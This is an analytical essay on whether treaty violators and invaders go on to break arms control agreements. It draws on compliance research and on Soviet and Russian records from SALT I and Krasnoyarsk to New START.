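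Because there were so few exits from security treaties, Schmidt added a case history, in which leadership does seem to have mattered. In 1966 President de Gaulle took France out of the agreement governing NATO members' forces on one another's soil. President Johnson ordered American officials to avoid recriminations. Secretary of State Dean Rusk nevertheless asked de Gaulle whether the order for American troops to leave included the dead in military cemeteries, and senior American and West German officials pressed for tougher terms in later talks to punish France. NATO members ratified fewer treaties with France until de Gaulle died in 1970, and by 1972 the rate was back to normal.

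The reaction outside the alliance was quite different. Schmidt searched two months of The Japan Times and found heavy coverage of the crisis but no official Japanese comment. The Soviet Union was the alliance's main rival, but its ambassador in Paris said that Moscow would gladly sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France, which had just walked out on its allies.

The NATO officials in this account were angry and wanted to punish France. Schmidt does not report anyone concluding that France would cheat on its other treaties, so their reaction is closer to what Downs and Jones call a linkage penalty than to a loss of trust. Much of the 7.9 percent may also reflect a wish to punish. A count of ratifications cannot show whether a government doubts the word of the state that left or wants to punish it.

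The larger difficulty in applying these findings to an invader is that nearly all the exits were lawful. In all but two of the 222, the timing fit the treaty's own withdrawal clause. The data omit cases in which a state stops complying without giving notice. Schmidt reasons that this omission makes the measured effect too small. That is plausible, since a flagrant breach ought to cause more anger than a notified departure, but it remains a guess. The split between members and non-members also does not apply neatly to an invasion, which breaks the UN Charter. Almost every state belongs to the Charter, yet only some of them feel the consequences.

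Schmidt describes research on alliances in which Crescenzi and colleagues (2012) argue that governments judge a state's reliability partly by how it has treated countries whose foreign policies resemble their own. On that view, Poland would learn more from Russia's treatment of Ukraine than Brazil would. Schmidt finds that a government's direct dealings with a state count for more than anything it infers from the experience of others.

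Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, argues that when a state leaves a treaty, the remaining members come under pressure to reform it so that cooperation can continue, while damaged relations with the departing state hinder negotiations on other subjects. In arms control, the remaining members may therefore tighten the old agreement among themselves, but they will find it harder to negotiate a new one that includes the state that left.

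### Whether signing holds a government to its promise

Partners' reactions reveal little about whether a violator will comply next time. To study that, researchers need a treaty whose violations they can count year by year. The best-studied example is Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding agreement, which commits members that accept it to letting residents pay foreigners for imports, interest and other current dealings. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent. The IMF rarely punishes violators, but it publishes data on members' currency restrictions, so the record is far more complete than for any secret weapons programme.

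It is also a worse record than the optimists about treaty compliance might expect. Between 1967 and 1997, governments that had accepted the obligation nevertheless restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 country-years, or 26 percent. Governments that had not accepted it did so 76 percent of the time. (Some of the 26 percent may have been legal, because the IMF's board can approve restrictions temporarily.)

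Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, compared 133 countries to find how much of the gap was due to the legal commitment, allowing for economic growth, the balance of payments, swings in trade prices and how recently each country had last imposed restrictions. A typical country had an 87 percent chance of restricting payments in a given year without the commitment and a 69 percent chance with it, a difference of 18 points. The difference varied with the time since a country had last restricted payments. It reached about 27 points after two years and had practically vanished by the sixth year.

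Simmons's explanation is that a government that has recently broken its promise takes particular care in the years just afterwards to repair its reputation with investors. In this account, the pressure comes from traders and investors who can take their business elsewhere. Arms control has no obvious equivalent, so a state that has recently violated an arms treaty may not take the same care.

The comparison can mislead because governments choose whether to sign. Suppose half of all governments like open currency markets and restrict payments 20 percent of the time whatever they have signed, while the other half like controls and restrict them 80 percent of the time. If only the first half signs, signatories will appear 60 percentage points more compliant even though the treaty has changed nobody's conduct. Simmons adjusted for measurable economic differences, but a government's private preference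 for open markets does not appear in the statistics.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found signs of exactly this. In the four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions dropped from 70 to 31 percent. Their conduct in those years was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. This is not surprising, given that the IMF usually urges a member to accept Article VIII only after it has removed most of its restrictions. Much of the improvement, in other words, came before the promise.

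Von Stein then estimated three things together: which governments signed, when signatories imposed restrictions, and when non-signatories did. This method can detect unmeasured reasons for signing through a correlation. If governments that were unexpectedly keen to sign were also unexpectedly reluctant to restrict payments, some hidden trait probably explained both. Von Stein found such a correlation among signatories, and concluded that hidden selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the treaty's apparent effect, depending on how long ago a country had last imposed restrictions. The commitment still lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 points in a country's first year without them. In the second year it had almost no effect, whereas the standard method put the effect at 23 points.

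Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments that were likely to comply anyway and keep them complying when it becomes inconvenient, so evidence of one effect is not evidence against the other. They also objected that von Stein's method relies on strong assumptions about how the hidden traits are distributed, and argued that selection does not explain much of the difference between the two sets of results. Nobody can observe these traits directly, so the dispute is hard to settle with these data. Simmons and Hopkins seem right that a treaty can have both effects, though, and von Stein's own figures leave some room for a constraining effect in the first year.

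The dispute matters less for forecasting. If signatories comply more than non-signatories, a signature predicts compliance whether the treaty caused it or governments already willing to comply were the ones that signed. The difference becomes important when circumstances change. A government that complied because the treaty suited it may stop when the treaty no longer does, and von Stein concludes that the legal commitment would then do little to keep it complying.

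On von Stein's account, the conditions for joining a treaty can also sort governments, because a government that does not mean to comply will be less willing to meet them. An arms treaty, for example, might require a new member to destroy some weapons or open some sites before it receives any benefit. Simmons's 2010 review draws the same distinction between burdens imposed up front, which separate sincere governments from opportunistic ones, and consequences imposed after a violation, which can change what a government wants to do.

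Such a screen can also turn away the wrong governments. An honest state that fears attack may refuse inspections, as Coe and Vaynman argue, while a determined cheat with good hiding places might accept them. The IMF's screen worked in large part because the condition of entry, open currency markets, was the same conduct that the treaty required. The nearest equivalent in arms control would be some years of observed restraint before the treaty took full effect.

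### What the monetary record shows about repeat violators

In the same data, a signatory that had restricted payments the year before was much more likely than others to do so again. By von Stein's estimates, a restriction the year before would raise a 2 percent chance to roughly 58 percent. If the last violation was two years earlier, there was no clear extra risk, apart from a slow decline in risk as more years passed.

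So a violation was a fairly good predictor that the same violation would continue, but a much less reliable predictor of a fresh one after the state had returned to compliance. Part of the reason is surely that a currency restriction is usually a standing regulation, which stays in place for another year without a new decision. The economic crisis behind it may also last for years. Starting a secret weapons programme does take a new decision, although an existing programme also tends to continue.

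Simmons's list of violators supports this. The Dominican Republic had restrictions in every year from 1967 to 1997. Over the same period, Britain had them only from 1967 to 1971 and Japan only from 1968 to 1970. An observer who classed all three as unreliable in 1970 would have been right only about the Dominican Republic.

A government's conduct at home was a better guide. Simmons looked separately at countries that had accepted the commitment, using data from 1982 to 1995 and a six-point rating of the rule of law from a firm that assesses political risk for investors. A rise from 2.3 to 5.7 on that scale, with other factors held constant, lowered the chance of a violation by 45 percentage points. Democracy made no difference. This link between conduct in one field and treaty compliance in another gives some support to the view that both reflect a common underlying trait. Simmons thinks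 investors explain the link, because a country known for protecting property has more to lose by breaking a monetary treaty. If that is the reason, the result may not extend to arms control, where the partners are other governments and the benefits of cheating are military.

### When other members cheat

A state's own record may matter less than what it sees other states doing. In the monetary data, violations clustered by region. When restrictions became much more common among a country's neighbours (a rise of two standard deviations), its own chance of a violation rose by 62 percentage points. Simmons tested several measures of economic pressure and none made the pattern disappear, though a shared shock that these measures missed could still explain it.

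Kaplow's *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* examines a similar question for nuclear weapons. Kaplow argues that many governments will give up a weapon only as long as enough others do the same. Suppose a government will comply if it expects at least 80 percent of the other members to comply. It expects 90 percent when it joins, so it complies. Several violations then come to light, it lowers its estimate to 70 percent, and it begins to cheat, although neither its character nor the treaty's terms have changed. Kaplow found strong support for this argument in data on violations of the nuclear non-proliferation regime, the set of agreements built around the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

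Kaplow measures the record of the whole regime, so the result gives little evidence about whether a particular violator will offend again. But if a state with a bad record joins and others catch it cheating, the harm goes beyond the violation itself, because other members may begin to doubt whether compliance is worthwhile. Kaplow notes that some violations may matter more than others, and in a treaty among a few leading powers, a single one might be enough to convince every member that compliance is no longer worthwhile.

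Besides deterring cheating, verification can therefore reassure members that their partners are complying, provided those members believe that monitors would find any violations.

### What the public expects

Survey experiments avoid the problem of self-selection, because the researcher decides at random who hears that a state broke its word. Kim (2019), in *Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law*, used one to test whether breaking a treaty on one subject makes people less likely to expect a state to keep treaties on others. In late 2016, 1,098 Americans read that South Korea had promised the United States in a security treaty not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some then read that an independent monitoring body had found South Korea violating the treaty in its treatment of captured North Korean agents, while others read that South Korea had complied. Both groups judged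 whether South Korea would keep a proposed new treaty against destroying historical artefacts in war.

News of the violation lowered Americans' confidence by 23.3 points out of 100. (Kim converted their answers from a seven-point scale, so this is not a fall in a stated probability.) Confidence fell this much even though respondents also read that independent monitors would check the new treaty and had a good record of detecting such destruction. If respondents had reasoned like the governments in formal models, good monitoring should have made the past violation matter less. It may have done so, but Kim did not vary the monitoring, so there is no way to tell whether the drop would have been greater without it.

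Kim then kept the violation in every version of the story and changed the subject of the new treaty. Americans were least confident about another treaty on prisoners of war. Their confidence was 4.7 points higher for a treaty on artefacts, and a further 10 points higher for one on tariffs. This is roughly what believers in separate reputations would predict, since confidence was higher when the new treaty's subject was less related to the original violation.

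Kim points out that this comparison cannot show how much of the difference the violation caused, because everyone in this part of the experiment had heard about it. Americans may trust South Korea more on tariffs than on prisoners whatever it has done, and no group heard good news and then judged a tariff treaty. To address this, Kim asked respondents for their reasons, and those who were more trusting often wrote that the two subjects were unrelated. That helps, but people's explanations of their own answers are not very reliable evidence. The drop of 23.3 points was also for a treaty on a different subject from the one South Korea had broken, so even on Kim's reading, distrust spread to some extent from one subject to another.

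In a parallel survey, 1,000 South Koreans predicted what Americans would believe. They also expected a violation to damage American trust, and expected the damage to be worst for another treaty on prisoners. But they thought Americans would be about equally suspicious of treaties on artefacts and tariffs, whereas Americans distinguished between the two. Kim suggests that citizens may overestimate how much a violation harms their country's reputation, and press their government to comply for that reason. Even an exaggerated fear could deter cheating, because a government's decision depends on the loss it expects.

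Because South Korea is an American ally, the experiment is limited in what it can show about invaders. Kim suggests that Americans may have excused the violation because they already saw South Korea as a friend, and proposes repeating the experiment with a country they regard as an outsider. There is some reason to expect Americans to be less forgiving of such a country. The sample, drawn from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, also leaned liberal, although Kim reports that the results held after weighting it to resemble the population.

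Other experiments show that the law itself affects opinion. Simmons's review describes surveys by the political scientist Michael Tomz in which respondents were much more likely to oppose a policy after hearing that it violated international law. International agreements also raised their expectations of compliance. Even where public opinion influences a government, people must first learn of the violation, so public opinion is a weak restraint on covert cheating, and weaker still where the government controls the news.

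### Whether leaders judge by the past

The officials who negotiate treaties may not think as the public does. Scholars have argued for decades about how officials judge other states, but mostly in connection with resolve, meaning a state's willingness to fight or to carry out a threat. Kim's survey of the field cites Daryl Press for the view that policymakers judge the credibility of another state's threat by its present conduct and pay little attention to its past conduct. Jonathan Mercer argues that the same behaviour leads to different conclusions depending on who is judging whom, because leaders forgive in an ally what they would hold against an adversary. On the other side, Schmidt cites Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo among those who think the consequences of a broken commitment extend across situations, periods and partners.

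Another scholar in Kim's survey, Shiping Tang, describes a "cult of reputation" among leaders, who constantly worry that others will judge them by their past actions but do not judge other states that way. The South Korean and American answers show a milder form of this mismatch. Americans did hold the violation against South Korea, but more selectively than South Koreans expected.

Conclusions about resolve do not necessarily apply to treaties. An invasion can give a government a reputation for resolve, because it has shown that it will use force and accept the consequences, but also a terrible reputation for keeping its word. A threat may also be vague, whereas a treaty is written and public, so there is less doubt about what a state promised. Kim argues that this should make reputation more important for treaties than for threats. If so, Press's account could be right about how leaders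 read threats in a crisis but a poor guide to how they choose treaty partners.

Mercer's argument is the more troubling for arms control, where the partners are usually adversaries. If officials are quick to hold violations against a rival and slow to credit it with good faith, years of compliance may do little to improve its standing. Officials would then underestimate how often rivals keep their agreements. But whether they are too harsh depends on how often violators cheat again, which studies of officials' beliefs cannot measure.

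### What a direct test would need

None of the work by Schmidt, Simmons, von Stein, Kaplow or Kim compares how often states that have used force broke arms treaties with how often other states did. Kaplow comes closest in subject, with data on nuclear violations, but studies how the whole regime's record affects its members. The monetary studies follow individual violators over time, but cheating on monetary commitments brings no military advantage.

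Such a test would be difficult to do well, first because there would probably be few cases. Suppose researchers matched 40 cases in which a member of an arms treaty had recently used force with 40 in which the member had not, and found cheating in eight of the first group and four of the second. The rate is twice as high in the first group, but if both groups were equally prone to cheat, a gap at least that wide would still occur by chance about one time in four.

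Uneven detection could also produce a gap in recorded violations between groups that cheat equally often. If both groups cheated 15 percent of the time, but monitors caught 80 percent of the violations by states that had used force and only 40 percent of the violations by others, the recorded rates would be 12 and 6 percent. Researchers would have to estimate each group's detection rate before they could trust the comparison.

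Self-selection would also remain a problem. Von Stein's work suggests that signatories differ from other states well before they sign, so if invaders rarely cheated, that would be reassuring mainly about treaties like the ones they had chosen to join.

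## The Soviet Union: invasions and arms treaties, 1956 to 1991

Invaders are hard to compare with other states because they differ in much besides their use of force. The Soviet record instead allows a comparison of how one state behaved under different treaties in the same years. On 10 April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Less than seven weeks later it signed the ABM Treaty and SALT I, the first agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range missiles. The same leaders approved all three, less than four years after sending troops into Czechoslovakia. They largely kept SALT I, secretly broke the biological convention on an enormous scale, and violated the ABM Treaty with a radar too large to conceal. A forecast based on the invasion alone would have been the same for all three treaties.

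This method can suggest why the Soviet Union kept some treaties and broke others, although with so few treaties several explanations may fit. It cannot show whether invaders break treaties more often than other states do, because no one can observe whether the Soviet Union would have kept more of them if it had not invaded other countries.

### What the invasions did to arms talks

Soviet forces crushed an uprising in Hungary in November 1956, but arms talks hardly paused. The Soviet government published a new disarmament plan within two weeks, and a United Nations subcommittee that included both superpowers was meeting again by the following March. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a nuclear test ban in Geneva.

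The invasion of Czechoslovakia, on the night of 20 August 1968, did more damage. The United States and the Soviet Union had been about to announce a summit and the start of talks on long-range missiles. President Johnson cancelled the announcement, and the talks did not open until 17 November 1969, nearly fifteen months after the invasion. Part of the delay was due to Richard Nixon, who took office in January 1969 and spent months reviewing American policy. The delay came at a bad time, because the United States had first flight-tested missiles carrying several warheads for separate targets four days before the invasion, and SALT I, the agreement that came out of the talks, did not limit the number of warheads.

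Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. Days later President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, which he had signed in June, and the Senate never held one. Both governments nevertheless said they would respect the treaty's limits. Talks on medium-range missiles began during the occupation and produced a treaty in December 1987, more than a year before the last Soviet troops left.

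The invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan affected what Washington would negotiate or ratify, but neither led it to leave an arms treaty already in force. The American response looks more like what Downs and Jones call a linkage penalty than a new judgment that Moscow would cheat. However, many of the senators who opposed SALT II also doubted that the United States could verify Soviet compliance.

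### The test ban and SALT I

The 1963 test ban outlawed nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, as well as underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. With no inspectors, each side relied on its own sensors to detect sound waves, ground tremors and radioactive particles from a distance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no clear violation of this or any later test ban.

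The Reagan administration disagreed. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a secret directive that the government later released in part, accuses Moscow of letting radioactive material from underground tests drift abroad on numerous occasions. That would breach the treaty's wording, but it is much less serious than secretly exploding a bomb in the atmosphere. The ban also restricted Moscow fairly little, because both superpowers could keep developing warheads underground.

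SALT I froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union could keep about 1,618 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, against 1,054 for the United States. The Soviet Union could also have as many as 950 launch tubes on submarines, but beyond a certain number it had to dismantle an older launcher for each new one. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

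Moscow did dismantle the older launchers. In a message to Congress on 1 February 1985, President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating several other agreements but found it in compliance with the SALT I rules on dismantled missile sites and submarines (Reagan Library, 1985). By December his administration had added SALT I to the list of violations, because of how Moscow was using the remaining facilities at former SS-7 missile sites. Even if that charge was right, Moscow had kept to the numerical limits.

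The SALT I limits were not very demanding. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, point out that some treaties between Washington and Moscow did little more than ratify forces that each side would probably have chosen anyway. SALT I is therefore better evidence of compliance than of effectiveness.

The two governments also had a private forum for complaints, the Standing Consultative Commission. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record* cites a 1979 State Department report that listed eight American and six Soviet complaints over the previous seven years, all of which the commission had resolved.

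### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed each side only a token missile defence, so that neither could hope to attack and then shoot down the other's retaliatory missiles. Its negotiators paid special attention to large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once. A nationwide defence would need a network of these radars, and each took roughly five to seven years to build. Interceptors and launchers were quicker to make and easier to hide, so a new radar would be the earliest sign that a side was building a banned nationwide defence. The treaty therefore restricted new early-warning radars to the country's periphery, facing outward, where they could detect incoming missiles but not track them over the interior.

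In July 1983 American intelligence found a radar of this kind under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory. The receiver building was 270 feet high and 500 feet long, according to a case study of the dispute by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021). It was too large to hide, and Soviet diplomats did not try to hide it. They said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

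*Krasnoyarsk* (2019), an article by the arms control scholar Michael Krepon on Arms Control Wonk, summarises the best account of the decision to build at Krasnoyarsk, by two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savelyev and Nikolay Detinov. A site at Norilsk, in the far north, would have been legal, but it would have meant building in severe weather without infrastructure. Krasnoyarsk was cheaper, and support from the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff decided the matter. Officials knew that the site broke the treaty but doubted that Washington would see more than a technical violation.

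Other evidence supports the insiders' account, though they have a motive to make such a decision look innocent. The CIA concluded in 1986 that the radar's main purpose was to detect and track missiles, and that it closed the last gap in the Soviet warning network. Some Pentagon officials thought the site was ideal for directing a nationwide defence. Podvig and Woolf consider the radar unsuitable for that and doubt that the violation had much military significance.

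Soviet internal papers were more candid than Soviet diplomats' statements. In December 1986 the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote, in an internal note published by George Washington University, that the radar contradicted the ABM Treaty because it faced inland. A year later six senior officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, were still seeking a trade. Their memorandum, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, also published by the university, suggests mothballing the radar if the United States did the same with its radars in Greenland and Britain. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment if both sides promised not to leave the treaty for ten years.

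The United States insisted that the radar be demolished, and in September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985, agreed without conditions. The next month Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty (Los Angeles Times, 1989). He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out, which is hard to believe given that he had signed the 1987 memorandum.

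The compliance condition, p > G/(G + L), wrongly predicts that the Soviet Union would not build the radar, since the chance of detection (p) was close to 1. The condition assumes that detection wipes out the gain, but American satellites could only photograph the radar, not stop it from working, and someone still had to make Moscow take it down. Trachtenberg's *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026) records a symposium at which Susan Koch, a former US arms control official, said that Soviet leaders had assumed Washington would not demand compliance.

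They had some reason to think so. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past agreements an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, and nine months later he signed a new one with the radar still standing. But American officials also warned that, while the dispute continued, they could not complete a treaty Gorbachev badly wanted, which would cut long-range missiles. Stefanovich (2020) adds that Moscow feared an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, which would have cleared the way for Reagan's planned missile defences. The threat that finally mattered to Moscow was therefore the loss of arms control itself, and such a threat works only on a government that wants the treaties.

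### The secret biological weapons programme

Each party to the Biological Weapons Convention promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins as weapons, and to destroy any it had. The convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected another of breaking it could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union expanded its existing weapons programme by creating Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines and used this work as cover for developing weapons. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and said Biopreparat had about 30,000 employees at some 40 sites. By his account, the whole Soviet programme, including military laboratories, employed about 60,000 people. Alibek had reasons to impress American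 audiences, but other defectors and later visits to the sites confirmed that the programme was vast.

Outsiders had only fragmentary evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Moscow blamed tainted meat. American officials believed that the spores had come from a military laboratory, and were later proved right. Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, notes that the United States was accusing Moscow of running an offensive biological programme by 1984. But Washington did not understand the scale of Biopreparat until one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia acknowledged the programme only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

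Alibek says he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited former American weapons sites in 1991 and found nothing. If that belief was common, the lack of inspections did harm in two ways, by hiding the Soviet programme and by leaving Soviet officials without evidence that the Americans had stopped. This fits Kaplow's argument that states comply only while they expect enough others to comply. However, the belief would also have been convenient for officials running an illegal programme.

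### Destroying missiles under inspection

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It required each side to declare its missiles and their locations, and to let the other side's inspectors visit the declared bases and watch the missiles being destroyed. Inspectors also kept a permanent watch outside one missile factory in each country.

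By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers, according to Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. The missiles included 654 SS-20s, the mobile three-warhead missiles that had alarmed Western Europe. Together, the destroyed missiles could carry 3,154 warheads, more than three times as many as the United States gave up. This was deep cooperation, and it began while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

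The US government listed six minor Soviet violations. Hafemeister, who worked on arms treaties for the Senate, attributes most of them to Soviet sloppiness and disputes over procedure. For instance, Soviet crews moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times, although the rules required them to transport the two separately. Inspectors found two missiles at a base that should no longer have had any. For ten days in March 1990, Soviet officials refused to let Americans X-ray missiles leaving a factory, until the two sides agreed on a new procedure.

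A more serious problem emerged in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23s, a type of missile the treaty covered. Moscow had supplied 72 of them to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without telling Washington. The Soviet Union had destroyed 239 SS-23s, so nearly a quarter of the known missiles of that type had not been counted. Moscow said it had handed over the 72 missiles before the treaty took effect, and the three allies were not parties to it. The US government concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the rules on destroying the parts that carry the warheads. Hafemeister replies that American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss similar missiles that West Germany owned.

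The 72 missiles were under 4 percent of the combined total, and Hafemeister did not think the minor violations mattered militarily. Still, the undeclared missiles were held by the armies of Soviet allies, which the treaty did not bind, and Washington learned of them from an East German announcement. Russia's later violation of the same treaty, with a new cruise missile, began after the treaty's inspections had ended.

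### The American charges of 1985

In a February 1985 message, Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating the ABM Treaty, the 1963 test ban, the Biological Weapons Convention, SALT II, the Geneva Protocol on chemical and biological warfare, and the Helsinki Final Act, a political agreement on European security. In December a White House directive described a "pattern of Soviet noncompliance". An official advisory panel had already alleged "material breaches" of half of the 26 arms agreements Moscow had joined, according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*. The official Soviet news agency dismissed the December charges as an "anti-Soviet song and dance".

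Many American specialists thought that the administration was treating disputes over wording as proof of cheating. In Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*, Krepon said that the Soviets usually exploited ambiguities in treaties, which critics of arms control then labelled violations. SALT II, for instance, allowed each side one new type of land-based intercontinental missile, and American experts said that the Soviet SS-25 was a second. Moscow called it an updated version of an older missile, and some analysts thought it might count as one under the treaty's loose definition. Because SALT II was unratified, the White House itself described the SS-25 as a breach of a political commitment.

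Ambiguity does not excuse every alleged Soviet violation. Thomas Longstreth of the Arms Control Association, a private group that supports arms control treaties, told Time that the Krasnoyarsk radar and the SS-25 were real issues. Krepon recalls that prominent supporters of arms control, including George Kennan and Robert McNamara, rejected in print the Soviet cover story about the radar.

The charge about underground nuclear tests held up worst. A 1974 treaty limited them to 150 kilotons, and Washington said that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Analysts estimated the size of an explosion from its seismic waves, which travel more strongly from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than from the American one in Nevada. If they corrected too little for this difference, they overestimated Soviet explosions. A tenfold larger explosion raises the seismic magnitude by only about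 0.75, so a correction that was 0.15 too small would make a 150-kiloton test look like one of nearly 240. Hafemeister, who worked on the question at the State Department, says that six American agencies split three to three in 1987 before Reagan decided to charge a "likely" violation. Americans took measurements at the Soviet site in 1988, and the next administration withdrew the charge in 1990.

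The claim that Moscow had supplied fungal toxins for use in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan is doubtful. Independent scientists argued that the yellow spots offered as evidence were bee droppings, and nobody has confirmed the attacks. The broader charge that the Soviet Union had an offensive biological weapons programme was correct, and if anything the programme was larger than alleged.

A count of alleged violations is a poor measure of how dangerous a treaty partner is. The 1985 list included both Moscow's failure to give notice of a military exercise in 1981 and a secret germ weapons programme. Schneider (2026), in *The INF Treaty and New START*, cites the December charges as evidence that Soviet and Russian violations have been "numerous and consistent" for decades. "Numerous" is fair, but "consistent" is hard to defend because Moscow kept other treaties.

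### Whether the Soviet Union kept only what others could check

A common reading of this record is that Moscow kept the treaties that others could check and broke those they could not. The best support comes from Gorbachev's last years in power, between 1988 and 1991, when his government destroyed missiles in front of American inspectors while Biopreparat secretly continued its work on biological weapons. Both happened under the same leader in the same years, so neither the leader nor the period can explain the difference in compliance. The contrast between SALT I and the Biological Weapons Convention under Leonid Brezhnev in the 1970s also supports this reading.

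The Krasnoyarsk radar does not fit this pattern, because the Soviet Union built it in plain view of American satellites even though the ABM Treaty clearly forbade it. Monitoring failed to prevent this violation but later helped to reverse it. Washington could describe the violation precisely and keep pressing until Moscow gave way, six years after the discovery. With biological weapons, Washington could offer only suspicions, and Moscow simply denied them.

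The treaties also differed in how much Moscow had to give up. The test ban and SALT I were easy to verify but required little sacrifice, so either fact could explain Soviet compliance. Only the INF Treaty was easy to verify and also required a significant sacrifice. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, call it a "hugely unequal agreement" that Soviet leaders still saw as being in the national interest. Gorbachev may have accepted inspectors because he already meant to destroy the missiles, in which case the inspections reflected his intentions as well as restraining them. Earlier Soviet leaders had resisted such access, and Podvig and Woolf note that most experts attribute the treaty to better relations with Washington.

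Ford, who wrote as a senior State Department official, puts more weight on those relations and argues that Moscow cheated more when it saw itself as Washington's adversary. His argument fits the treaties on missiles and radars quite well, but not Biopreparat, which the Soviet Union founded during the détente of the early 1970s and kept running through the thaw of the late 1980s.

Gorbachev's government came to reject some of what its predecessors had done. In the speech in which he admitted the truth about the Krasnoyarsk radar, Shevardnadze also condemned the invasion of Afghanistan as a "gross violation" of Soviet law and ethics, as The Harvard Crimson's *Shevardnadze Says Soviet Union Will Observe Principle of Non-Intervention* (1989) reported. The invasion and the radar were already widely known, however, and the government went on denying that it had a biological weapons programme.

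## Russia: invasions and arms treaties since 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia took over its seat on the UN Security Council and its obligations under most of its arms treaties. Russia invaded Georgia in August 2008. An inquiry for the European Union found that Georgia had started the fighting by shelling the separatist region of South Ossetia, but that Russia's advance into the rest of Georgia went well beyond defence. Russia has since invaded Ukraine twice. In 2014 it seized Crimea and fought alongside separatists in the eastern Donbas region, and in February 2022 it invaded on a far larger scale.

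Vladimir Putin has led Russia as president or prime minister through all three wars, so a change of leader cannot explain why Russia kept some arms treaties and broke others.

| Date | Use of force | Conduct under arms treaties |
|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | None | Russia suspends the treaty on conventional forces in Europe |
| August 2008 | War with Georgia | At about this time, US officials notice suspicious missile activity |
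| April 2010 | Russian troops remain in two Georgian regions | Russia signs New START |
| March 2014 | Annexation of Crimea | New START inspections continue |
| July 2014 | War in the Donbas | The United States accuses Russia of violating the INF Treaty |
| February 2018 | War in the Donbas | Russia meets the New START limits on time |
| August 2019 | War in the Donbas | The INF Treaty ends |
| August 2022 | Full-scale war in Ukraine | Russia refuses New START inspections |
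| February 2023 | Full-scale war in Ukraine | Russia suspends New START |
| November 2023 | Full-scale war in Ukraine | Russia leaves the conventional forces treaty |
| February 2026 | Full-scale war in Ukraine | New START expires |

### Promises that the invasions broke

Ukraine inherited a large part of the Soviet nuclear arsenal, although Moscow kept the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect Ukraine's borders and not to threaten or use force against it. According to Arms Control Today's *Arms Checks Unaffected by Ukraine Crisis*, these assurances were a key factor in Ukraine's decision to give up the weapons and join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

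The United States, Britain and Ukraine called the seizure of Crimea a blatant violation of the memorandum. On 14 March 2014, four days before Russia annexed Crimea, a senior Russian Foreign Ministry official replied in an email to Arms Control Today that Russia had given its assurances to Ukraine's legitimate government, not to the people who had just taken power in what he called a coup. This excuse is weak because a state's commitments normally survive a change of government on either side. If they did not, Russia could cancel any promise to a neighbour by refusing to recognise its leaders. In the same email, the official reaffirmed a separate commitment, writing that inspections of Russian nuclear forces were continuing in a "regular and unhindered way".

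Russia's breach of the Budapest Memorandum was obvious without inspections, but detecting it did not help Ukraine because the memorandum provided for no penalty. Its signatories promised to consult one another if questions arose. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if anyone threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

The failure of the Budapest Memorandum is strong evidence about promises to a weaker state that has already disarmed, but much weaker evidence about arms limits between rivals that can respond in kind. Ukraine had handed over its last warheads by 1996 and had nothing left to withhold, and the United States and Britain could hardly retaliate by threatening Ukraine's borders themselves. When two armed states agree to limit weapons they both hold, each restrains itself in exchange for the other's continued restraint, so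 a state that catches its partner cheating can stop complying and start building.

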